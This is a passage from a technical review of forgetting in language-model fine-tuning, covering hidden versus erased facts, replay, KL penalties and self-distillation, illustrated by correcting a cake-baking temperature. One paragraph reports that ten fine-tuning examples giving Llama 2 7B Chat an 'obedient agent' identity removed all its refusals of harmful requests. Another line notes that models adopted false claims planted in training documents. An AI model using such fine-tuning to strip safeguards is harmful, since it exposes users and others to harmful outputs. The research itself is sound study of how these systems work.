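Their own results leave room for doubt that the facts were erased. The loss on the original people rose to about the level of a model that predicts answers only from how common they are, but accuracy stayed above zero. Some knowledge can survive despite a high average loss, because a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. A correct answer assigned a probability of 0.0001 adds as much loss as 13 correct answers assigned a probability of 0.5. In some runs, performance on the original people also improved after the initial drop, although the model never saw them again, which could not have happened if training had destroyed the knowledge.

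### Retraining on half of the lost facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether the knowledge was still there. They pretrained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about them. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of about 62,500 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

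They then took checkpoints from throughout the run, trained each one briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and even the last checkpoint recovered to 96%. Without this retraining, accuracy at the end of the run was about 20%. The recovered models were also marked more strictly, since they had to give the whole answer correctly, while the 20% figure counts only the first token.

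The split between the two halves makes this result convincing, because learning other people's birthdays could not have restored a person's birthday if the model had lost it.

Zheng and colleagues propose that a model needs both knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They argue that the first 150 steps damaged only the alignment. When they compared the directions in which the weights moved, they found that these steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the original question training had, which suggests that the steps were undoing that training.

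The same paper also reports a result from safety training. Llama 2 7B Chat originally refused all the harmful requests in a test. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient agent, it refused none. Training on ten refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because ten examples might be enough to reteach a general habit like refusing, but they can't teach the birthdays of 50,000 people.

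Describing the loss as one of "task alignment" doesn't fully explain it. The old and new questions had the same format, so it isn't obvious why learning to answer questions about new people should stop a model from answering the same questions about people it had already learned about.

### Three phases of forgetting

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* offers a mechanism. The researchers pretrained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on two sets of 2,000 invented people. They divided the possible answers for each attribute into two halves at random. People in set A had answers from one half, and people in set B had answers from the other. For example, everyone in A might come from Boston or Lima, and everyone in B from Oslo or Cairo. (The real lists had between 127 and 221 possible answers for each attribute.)

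The researchers then trained the model on 500 new people, without showing it the old ones again. When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model slowly forgot facts about A and B alike. When the new answers came only from B's half, facts about B were largely safe at first, while recall of A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** recall of A fell to 12% by about step 50, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
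- **Recovery:** as the model learned the new facts, part of its recall of A returned.
- **Erosion:** recall of A then declined slowly and did not return.

This first transformer had attention layers but no feed-forward layers. In a version with both, recall of A fell to 53% at step 30, rose to 93% and later declined to 75%.

### How one shift can hide thousands of facts

To find the cause, the researchers built a much simpler network that goes through the same three phases. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key for fact i is

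k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is the same for every fact, e_i is unique to fact i, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the keys have in common. In real text, questions about home towns similarly share most of their wording and differ only in the name. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, rescales it to a fixed length (normalization), and uses a second matrix to turn it into a logit for each possible answer.

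When the network trains on a new fact, the update also moves the hidden state of every other fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. This overlap has the same role as K in Ren and Sutherland's formula, which measures how far a change carries over from one question to another. The individual parts of the keys are nearly at right angles to one another, so the overlap between any two keys is close to α. An old fact's hidden state h therefore moves at a rate of about

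dh/dt = −α δ̄

Here δ̄ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, averaged over the new facts. Every old hidden state moves in the direction that reduces the new facts' average error, at a speed proportional to how much the keys have in common. Neither α nor δ̄ depends on which old fact we look at, so all the old hidden states move together, and this movement is the common shift.

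If the new answers come from both halves of the list, the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. If the new answers all come from one half, every error includes a push towards that half, so the average is large and raises the probability of Oslo and Cairo even for people from Boston.

The common shift also happens quickly. Each new fact's own error enters its hidden state with a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of new facts, while the average error enters every hidden state with a weight of α. With 128 new facts and an α of 0.5, as in the main simulation, the shared weight is 64 times as large, so the network learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns each person's answer.

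Suppose the model has learned that someone in set A comes from Boston. Suppose also that the common shift lowers the logits of A's cities by 3 and raises those of B's cities by 3.

| City | Half | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after the shift | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (correct) | A | 6.0 | 0.943 | 3.0 | 0.185 |
| Lima | A | 3.0 | 0.047 | 0.0 | 0.009 |
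| Oslo | B | 1.0 | 0.006 | 4.0 | 0.502 |
| Cairo | B | 0.5 | 0.004 | 3.5 | 0.304 |

The model now answers Oslo, so we would score the fact as forgotten on a test. But Boston is still 20 times as probable as Lima, because the shift changed both logits by the same amount. Subtracting the shift restores the original answer. Erosion is different because it changes the order within the half. If later training lowered Boston's original logit by 2 and raised Lima's by 1.5, Lima's would be 4.5 and Boston's 4.0, and subtracting the common shift would not restore Boston as the answer.

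The measurements match the first situation. In the simple network, recall of A fell to a low of 17%, but at that point the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 93% of the facts. In the transformer without feed-forward layers, the corresponding figures were 12% and 86%.

### Why the old answers come back

The shift explains the collapse, but the recovery depends on normalization. Suppose the part of a hidden state that identifies one fact has length 1, and the network adds a common shift of length 2 at right angles to it. The total length is then √5, or about 2.24. Normalization scales the state back to length 1, which shrinks the identifying part to about 0.45. A large common shift therefore leaves only a small part of the normalized state to identify each fact.

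Early in training, this helps with the new facts. The network has never seen these people, so the individual parts of their hidden states point strongly to wrong answers, and shrinking those parts reduces the loss. Once the network has learned where each person comes from, the individual parts point to the right answers, and shrinking them increases the loss. Training then reduces the shift for both old and new facts.

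If s is the size of the shift and σ is the size of the individual part, the researchers show that, approximately,

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_shared − sγ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. The two γ terms are margins. The shared margin measures how much the common direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and the individual margin measures the same thing for the individual parts. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the shift grows when σγ_shared is larger than sγ_individual and shrinks when it is smaller.

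With σ set to 1, the shift can first grow and then shrink. Early on, when s is 0.5, the shared margin might be 0.2 and the individual margin −1. The bracket is then 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the shift grows. Later, when s is 2, the shared margin might have fallen to 0.02 and the individual margin risen to 0.8. The bracket is then 0.02 − 1.6 = −1.58, so the shift shrinks. If the margins stayed at those values, the shift would settle at 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025. In practice, both margins fade as the network learns the new facts, so the pull can weaken before the shift has completely disappeared.

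Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_shared, which has no term to reverse the shift, and in the simulation the old facts never recovered. A fuller version of the equation reproduced the size of the shift to within 1% of its range. However, it used margins taken from the same run, so this result tests the formula but doesn't show whether it can forecast a new run.

Erosion has no such restoring force. Each new key overlaps slightly with each old key in a way specific to that pair, and the small changes this causes accumulate while the network is still making errors on the new facts. The overlaps also affect which wrong answers the network gives. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact.

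The common shift barely affected facts about B, because their answers were in the favoured half. But these facts eroded steadily as the network rearranged that half to fit the new people, and subtracting the shift barely improved their recall. A fact can therefore seem unaffected during the collapse and still suffer lasting damage later.

### Subtracting the shift from a transformer

The researchers next tested whether the common shift causes the collapse in a transformer. At each checkpoint, they averaged the change in logits since the start of fine-tuning over all the A facts about the same attribute, then subtracted that average. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. In the version with feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. Since the researchers subtracted the same numbers for everyone in A, the subtraction could not have added any information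 about where a particular person came from.

In the reverse test, adding only the average change to the original logits produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower than the real one. The average change seems to leave the old answers only slightly ahead of competing answers, and changes specific to each fact then put many of them behind. Those specific changes alone did not cause a collapse in either transformer.

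The timing also fits. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the number of steps before recall of the old facts reached its lowest point varied about threefold, but the model had always learned 36–44% of the new facts by then. This range isn't universal, since with 125 new people instead of 500, recall of the old facts didn't start to return until the model had learned 89% of the new ones. In the simple network, the shift always peaked when the individual margin became positive, whatever share of the new facts the network had learned.

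Restoring some of the weights to their earlier values showed which ones produced the shift. In the transformer without feed-forward layers, 84% of the shift came from the attention weights that determine what information a layer passes on, and only 11% from those that determine which tokens it draws information from. With feed-forward layers, those layers and the information-passing attention weights each contributed nearly half. This agrees with the finding in *How do language models learn facts?* that attention patterns stay stable during the collapse. Both sets of results place the change in the parts of the network that store associations, but the subtraction shows that much of the apparent corruption was reversible.

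Preventing the collapse doesn't necessarily save the facts, however. In the simple network, the researchers removed the shared part of the update at every step. Recall of A no longer collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% in the ordinary run. The lasting loss came from erosion, which the intervention didn't address, rather than from the early collapse.

### Invented people and real products

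The researchers designed the small transformers' data to meet the conditions for a common shift. To see whether the same thing happens in a model trained on ordinary text, they used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. The 422 old facts covered matters such as manufacturers, headquarters and citizenship. The paper says the model answered these correctly before fine-tuning, but gives its accuracy on them at that stage as 87%, so 87% is the baseline.

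In separate runs, the researchers taught the model two kinds of new fact. The first were about invented people, who were randomly given real employers, cities, nationalities and languages. The second were about the manufacturers of real but little-known products. No new answer began with the same token as any of the old answers tested, so the new answers formed a separate group, like B's half of the cities.

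Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%. For most of the facts it had missed, the model had already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers, but had continued the sentence in some other way. A few steps of training on factual sentences corrected this. Recall then fell in both runs. It later partly recovered and then slowly declined in the run with invented people, but kept falling in the run with real products, even after the model had learned every new fact.

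The researchers attribute the contrast to how much a name indicates about the answer. An invented name gives no clue to an employer, so the common shift can't help any further once it has moved the model towards the right group of answers. A product's name often hints at its manufacturer. If it sounds like a car, the manufacturer is probably a carmaker. The shared direction therefore remains useful, the shared margin stays positive, and training doesn't undo the shift. If this is right, the regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly can also keep the old ones hidden.

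The old facts appeared in many different kinds of sentence, so the researchers couldn't subtract one average as before and edited the weights instead. For each of 112 weight matrices, they calculated the total change since the start of fine-tuning. Each total is a sum of rank-one changes, each of which can move a layer's output along only one direction. They removed the largest rank-one change from every matrix. The results for the smaller set of 250 invented people and for the products follow.

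| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts recalled after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random rank-one change of the same size did not affect recall of the old facts. The real edit also kept the model's loss on ordinary text close to its original value, whereas fine-tuning alone had raised it.

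These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the loss was only hidden. At step 400, training on invented people had caused a loss of 49 percentage points, and the edit restored 32 of them, about two-thirds. For real products, it restored 24 of the 32 points lost, or three-quarters. The rest may have been erased, or the edit may have failed to uncover it. So even though the old facts never recovered on their own during the product run, most of them were still in the weights.

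The evidence that the facts survived is stronger than the explanation for the contrast. The researchers tested only one pretrained model, and they acknowledge that the two sets of new facts differ in other ways. Each invented person had four attributes, with answers drawn from a pool of 66, while the product facts covered only manufacturers, of which there were 407. The model also learned the product facts much faster. A better comparison would use the same products twice, once with their real manufacturers and once with the manufacturers shuffled. If recall of the old facts recovered only in the shuffled version, that would be good evidence that predictable answers keep old facts hidden.

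The researchers also chose new answers that the old facts never used, which makes a common shift likely. Ordinary fine-tuning data may overlap with old knowledge in less orderly ways. In the small transformer, new answers from both halves caused gradual forgetting, so there was no collapse to recover from.

### Recovery or relearning?

A fact is erased if the model has to relearn it before it can state it again. As with implanted beliefs, one successful recovery is much stronger evidence that the fact was hidden than a failed attempt is that it was erased, because the failure may only mean that the method was wrong.

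If retraining restores a fact, the fact wasn't necessarily hidden, because the model may have learned it again. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on instructions for up to ten passes, then trained the resulting checkpoints on about 40,000 web passages similar to the original pretraining text. This brought early checkpoints' scores on two knowledge tests back to the original level or higher. Late checkpoints improved but remained below it. Zhang and colleagues call the early losses pseudo forgetting and the later ones actual forgetting.

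Some of this recovery could have been relearning. Zhang and colleagues chose passages that the model already predicted well, to add as little new knowledge as possible. But such passages are also likely to contain facts the model learned earlier, and nothing kept the tested facts out of them. The late checkpoints did not recover fully, which suggests some erasure but doesn't prove it, since more passages or different ones might have restored more.

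The experiment by Zheng and colleagues largely answers this objection because it tested the model on a held-out half of the data. No retraining example contained those facts, so retraining could teach the model how to answer such questions again but could not supply the missing birthdays.

The weight edit goes further by using no retraining, but it may merely move the model back to an earlier point in training. The researchers calculated the edit by comparing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Removing the whole difference would restore the original model, including all its old facts, so removing part of it may simply undo some of the fine-tuning. The loss of new facts after the edit makes this a serious possibility.

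To check, the researchers compared each edited model with the model from the ordinary run at the point when both knew the same number of new facts. These are the results for real products.

| New facts recalled by both models | Old facts recalled by the ordinary model | Old facts recalled by the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 81% | 88% |
| 34% | 73% | 88% |
| 66% | 72% | 79% |

The edited model recalled more old facts every time, so the edit does something that stopping earlier would not. It also seems unlikely to have put hundreds of separate answers back into the weights. A rank-one change to a matrix can only move that layer's output forward or backward along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the question. The 112 changes together can do more than one alone, but a common push away from the new answers is a simpler explanation of the result.

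O'Neill and colleagues measured log-probabilities, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi counted lost answers. Neither study showed whether the lost facts could be recovered, so we can't tell from their results whether the facts were erased or only hidden.

None of these recovery experiments trained a model on text that contradicted the old facts. The new biographies never gave anyone from the old biographies a different home town. But the documents about cakes contradict 350 °F in every relevant sentence. The survival of unrelated facts therefore doesn't show that the old temperature would survive.

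### When hidden knowledge starts to disappear

Even if a fact is only hidden at first, further training may eventually erase it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long this takes. They trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand into, for example, six pairs of simpler symbols. They then continued training on sequences that used only three of the six pairs, so the models had to stop using some rules without learning any new ones.

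At the start of fine-tuning, about half of the expansions in the sequences the models generated used the deleted rules. This share soon fell to almost zero. But when a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still interpret it and predict what came next. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

Luo and colleagues attribute the two stages to different kinds of movement in the weights. Their optimiser, Adam, makes each update roughly the size of the learning rate η. While the training data consistently push the weights in one direction, t steps move them a distance proportional to ηt, so the number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is proportional to 1/η. Once the model has stopped using the deleted rules, the remaining updates fluctuate from batch to batch and the weights follow a random walk. The distance then grows as η√t,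 so the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/η².

A higher learning rate speeds up the loss of the underlying knowledge more than it speeds up the change in behaviour. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of steps before a model stopped producing the deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the number before it lost the ability to interpret them was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. For example, if the two stages took 100 and 10,000 steps at one learning rate, tripling the rate would cut them to about 33 and 1,100 steps.

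They also changed the loss so that training stopped suppressing a rule once it was unlikely enough. The models still lost the ability to interpret the rules on the same schedule, which is evidence that the later decay comes from random movement rather than continued suppression. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values could delay or even prevent the decay without slowing the initial change in behaviour.

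In a test with natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that point. When they added French back to the training data before the deterioration, the model recovered it immediately. After the deterioration, relearning was much less effective. The speed of recovery can therefore help to distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge, even when the retraining data contain the lost material, but the difference is a matter of degree.

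These results support the finding from the small biography models that fast and slow forgetting are separate processes, but they suggest a different cause for the slow one. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, old facts drift towards the answers of similar new facts. Luo and colleagues removed rules without adding any, and found that random movement was enough to cause slow forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning could involve both causes. Luo's team mainly tested grammar and whole languages, and in larger models that write computer code, the two stages separated only in some cases. It therefore remains uncertain how many steps a typical pretrained fact can stay hidden before further training erases it.

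## How can a fact be updated without losing others?

A model may at first only fail to recall a fact it still stores, but further training can erase that fact, so preventing the damage is safer than repairing it. The usual method is replay, which means training the model on old material alongside the new. Replay protects most knowledge well, but if the model keeps all its old answers, it also keeps the outdated one, so anyone correcting a fact has to choose which old answers to protect.

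### Replay and the KL penalty

Replay adds a second term to the loss:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new documents, L_replay is a loss on old text, and λ sets how much the old text counts. L_replay can simply be the next-token loss, as if pretraining had continued. It can also be the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current ones at each token of the old text:

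D_KL(π ‖ p) = Σ_i π_i log(π_i / p_i)

Here π_i is the probability that the original model gives token i, and p_i is the current probability. The resulting push on each logit is proportional to π_i − p_i, so it is zero until the predictions start to drift. This is the ordinary training rule with the original probabilities as the target.

Developers often can't access a model's pretraining text, but *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can use text sampled from the model instead. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its training text, so its samples resemble that text. On these samples, the two versions of the replay loss, the KL penalty and the next-token loss, give the same push on average. Suppose the original model names Virginia Woolf as an author with a probability of 0.90, and fine-tuning has lowered this to 0.60. The KL penalty pushes her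 logit up by 0.30. The next-token loss pushes it up by 0.40 when the sampled sentence names her, which happens nine times in ten, and down by 0.60 otherwise. These pushes also average 0.30, but they vary much more from sample to sample.

With a KL penalty, the sampled text only determines where the training program compares the two models' predictions, so it doesn't have to be true.

### How well self-generated replay works

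Marek and colleagues first trained a model with two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time the model learned a new one. In another run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Training on these examples alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting.

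They then pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at predicting the web pages. A strong KL penalty reduced this forgetting the most, with either real or self-generated pages.

In a third experiment, researchers taught Llama 3.2 1B, a chat model, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. The samples included the start of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. A KL penalty almost entirely prevented drops in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, both with these samples and with another model's pretraining data. Training on the other model's data with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than using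 no replay, perhaps because it forced the model to learn an unfamiliar collection of text.

Two other experiments also support replaying a model's own text. In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions. Their forgetting score, measured across 57 other subjects, was 0.352 without replay, 0.142 with 100 real examples and 0.070 with 100 self-generated ones. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks. In the worst case, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 13.9 points without replay and by 2.3 points with replay of the model's own outputs equal to 1% of the data.

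Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Yourself*, compared replay conversations written by different models. LoRA training on five language tasks lowered Llama 3 8B's score on school mathematics problems from 75.8% to 65.6%. Mixing in conversations the model had written itself kept the score at 74.2%, but with conversations from a Qwen model of similar size it fell to 62.4%. Self-generated replay doesn't always restore the full score. Llama 2 7B's instruction-following score fell from 44.6% to 0.7% after full fine-tuning, and was still only 25.1% with replay.

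### Learning rate, capacity and LoRA

A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but training takes longer. Marek and colleagues trained small English models on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps and brought little further benefit. With replay, they could use a high rate and reach the same loss much sooner, with little forgetting.

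Replay can't help if the model has no room for new information. Language models typically store two to four bits per parameter, so a model with six million parameters can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained one such model on about 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000. With a KL penalty, the first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A strong penalty stopped heavily trained models from reaching the target loss.

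Springer and colleagues had already found that heavily pretrained models are more easily damaged by changes to their weights. Limited capacity is another explanation for why these models are hard to fine-tune. It fits the failure of replay better than fragility does, because a penalty on old predictions should help if fragility were the only problem. But the evidence for limited capacity comes from very small models learning a whole language. Correcting one temperature replaces a number instead of adding one, so it should need almost no extra capacity.

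The evidence on LoRA is mixed. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues reported that it learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. In the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, it learned less but forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for both methods, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for LoRA. Without replay, it then preserved more mathematical ability than full fine-tuning in four of their five models, and it also learned the new tasks better in four of the five. LoRA's effect on forgetting seems to depend on how researchers train it, so developers can't rely on it to prevent forgetting.

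### Why learning new facts damages old ones

Researchers studying how new facts affect old ones first need to know which facts a model already has. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* defines four levels of knowledge. The team asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and recorded one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each set.

| Level | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
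|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Not needed |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Not needed |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct |

They then fine-tuned a PaLM 2 model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. A simple formula predicted its accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share learned) − 8.3 × (unknown share learned)

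Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns everything, the formula gives 36.4%. If training stops when the model has learned all the known facts but none of the unknown ones, it gives about 40.6%. Models learn unknown facts more slowly, so stopping early avoids much of the damage, but the model then misses most of the new facts.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* looked for a way to teach a model new facts without making it forget old ones. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and reserved a third set of highly known facts for testing. They used the known training facts to teach the model the question format, the unknown ones to measure learning, and the reserved ones to measure forgetting.

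Their main remedy was self-distillation. They trained the model on the known facts for one pass and froze a copy as a teacher. They then trained the model on both the known and the new facts, with a KL penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions on the same training questions. This required no separate replay text.

| Method | Unknown facts learned | Reserved facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
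| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Training only on known facts | Not applicable | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, accuracy on the reserved facts fell 2 percentage points from its peak, rather than about 15. Freezing everything except the attention layers also protected these facts, but only because the model learned almost none of the new ones. In two larger models, training the whole attention block still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one type of attention matrix. Freezing can therefore help a developer teach a model a format, but not change a fact.

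The researchers also tested why the damage occurs by teaching the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers. After a million facts, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers. In a test with 10,000 facts, forgetting rose steadily as the network's internal representations of the new names became more similar to those of real cities. The overlap between new and stored names acts here like K in Ren and Sutherland's formula.

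This suggests that limited capacity is not the main cause in that model. Recording one of about 200 countries takes roughly eight bits, so a million such facts would use less than 0.3% of the capacity of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue for another cause in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, which is that training on obscure facts teaches a model to attend to the type of question and ignore the name in it. The model then gives a plausible occupation or city instead of the right one. Fine-tuning on the better-known half of a dataset gave accuracy 4 to 7% higher than fine-tuning on the other half. The identifiers were as unfamiliar as the invented names but did little harm, which suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation. But this result doesn't rule guessing out, because a model could learn to guess only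 when it sees an identifier.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In ordinary supervised training, a model learns from text it didn't write. In on-policy training, it writes its own answers and learns from feedback on them. Reinforcement learning does this by scoring the answers and making high-scoring ones more probable.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge questions, supervised training raised its score on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points and did no measurable harm elsewhere. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference, so the penalty doesn't explain the advantage.

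Supervised training on correct answers that the original model had written still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it. This forgetting is consistent with the success of self-generated replay, because the original model's answers gave the model practice only at the new task.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest that reinforcement learning forgets less because it finds solutions close to the original model. They trained a small network to label handwritten digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit. Reinforcement learning could settle on whichever correct labels the network already favoured, while supervised training imposed an arbitrary choice of correct labels. The KL divergence from the original network on the new task accounted for 96% of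 the variation in forgetting. It accounted for 71% in language models, and Chen and colleagues found that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments.

When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels as close as possible to the original network's outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. But correcting a fact leaves less freedom than a task with many good solutions, because the cake model's wording can vary but its answer has to be 450.

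In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) developed an on-policy method that can teach a model facts. The same model acts as student and teacher, but only the teacher sees a worked answer or source text alongside the question. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's on text the student writes. The researchers taught Qwen 2.5 7B about natural disasters in 2025 from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. The last column shows results on questions that depended on the new facts without mentioning them directly.

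| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

The method took about four times as long as supervised training and did worse than it in a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak a teacher. The researchers measured forgetting only after teaching skills, so the experiment doesn't show how well older facts survived. The disasters were also new to the model and contradicted nothing it had learned.

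### When protection defends the outdated fact

If the original model says that cakes bake at 350 °F, a penalty for changing its predictions will defend that answer too. The following calculation isn't from any of these papers, but it uses the pushes on the logits described above. Suppose the new documents and the replay text both raise the question of cake temperature, in similar contexts. The new documents push the probability of "450" towards 1, and the KL penalty pushes it back towards its original value. The two pushes balance when

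p = (1 + κπ) / (1 + κ)

Here π is the original probability of "450", and κ is the weight of replay on this one question. The weight κ is λ multiplied by how often the question comes up in the replay text, divided by how often it comes up in the new documents. With π at 0.01, the results are as follows.

| Weight of replay on the question (κ) | Final probability of "450" | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
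| 0.01 | 0.99 | 450 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 450 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 450 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 350 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 350 |

As with mixed documents, longer training won't change these end points.

General replay text rarely causes this problem. If every new document gives a cake temperature but only one replay text in 100,000 does, κ is 0.0001 even with λ at 10. This fits the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose models adopted false claims even though half their training documents were ordinary web pages. But general text rarely mentions bread or biscuit temperatures either, so it gives little protection to the facts most like the target. The experiment with invented place names suggests that these facts are the most likely to be lost.

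Replay text about baking would protect those facts, but it would also bring back the old cake temperature. If one text in five gave the old temperature, κ would be 2 and the update would fail. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that could have this problem. It finds influential fragments of the new documents and has the original model continue them, so that replay covers knowledge that overlaps with the new facts. Given a fragment about preheating an oven for a cake, the original model would probably write 350, the old temperature.

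A theoretical analysis favours replay over weight penalties. In a simplified one-layer network, weight penalties change only how fast the model reaches its final state, while replay changes that state. Replay can therefore preserve old facts, but it can also permanently prevent an update.

Self-distillation on the training questions is riskier still for outdated facts, because the penalty applies to every new fact. With equal weights, κ is 1. Suppose the model doesn't know an answer and gives each of 100 candidates a probability of 0.01. After training, the right answer has a probability of 0.505 and each rival about 0.005, so the model is correct almost every time it answers greedily. If the model instead starts with 0.99 on the old answer, "350", it ends with 0.505 on the new answer, "450", and 0.495 on "350", and a small change in the prompt could reverse the answer. These figures ignore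 the experiment's temperature setting, which would make the new answer's lead somewhat larger. Good results on unknown facts therefore don't show that the method can correct confident errors.

Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. Suppose the model answers "450" with probability p, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0. In the simplest version, the average push on the logit of "450" is p(1 − p), compared with 1 − p in supervised training. When p is 0.01, the push is a hundred times weaker, because the model has to produce the new answer before training can reward it.

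Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, provide the closest experimental test of this conflict. They trained two models on ordinary tasks and on tasks that contradicted what the models knew, such as arithmetic in base nine and directions on a rotated compass. On the contradictory tasks, the models learned much more when the teacher wrote the training responses than when the student did, and lost almost no more general ability. This may be because a student that still follows the old rule writes responses in which the teacher can do little to correct the student. On most tasks, the models learned the most from ordinary supervised training, but they also forgot more than in most self-distillation settings where they learned as much as they could. However, these tasks tested new rules, so the results may not carry over to single facts.

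### Updating the cake model

For the cake model, a developer could combine the new documents with general replay text and replay text about baking that omits the old cake temperature. The original model could generate both kinds of replay text before training begins, so the developer would have time to search them.

A search for "350" alone would miss "177 °C" and "gas mark 4", and would remove harmless text about roast potatoes. The developer also has to find statements that depend on the old figure. For example, a cake recipe's baking time of 35 minutes depends on a moderate oven, so replaying the recipe would reinforce a consequence of the outdated fact. With a KL penalty, the developer can leave only the affected tokens out of the loss and still protect the rest of the recipe.

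The replay text should include the temperatures for bread, biscuits and roast meat, so that the model doesn't learn to answer 450 to every question about ovens. It should also include the fact that 350 °F is about 177 °C. If the correction reflects a real change in the world, the replay text should also include dated statements that are still true, such as "recipes in 2020 gave 350 °F".

The developer should run the same checks on the original model and on every checkpoint.

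| What to check | Example | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | The temperature for a sponge cake, in several wordings | Log-likelihood gap and sampled answers | The gap stops shrinking while 350 still leads |
| Its implications | Code for a smart oven, or a recipe with an error to find | Share of responses that use 450 °F | The model states the new figure but doesn't use it |
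| Similar facts | Temperatures for bread and roast chicken | Log-probability of the correct answer | "450" becomes more probable |
| Unrelated facts | The author of *A Room of One's Own* | Accuracy and log-probability of the correct answer | Log-probabilities fall, even if the answers stay correct |

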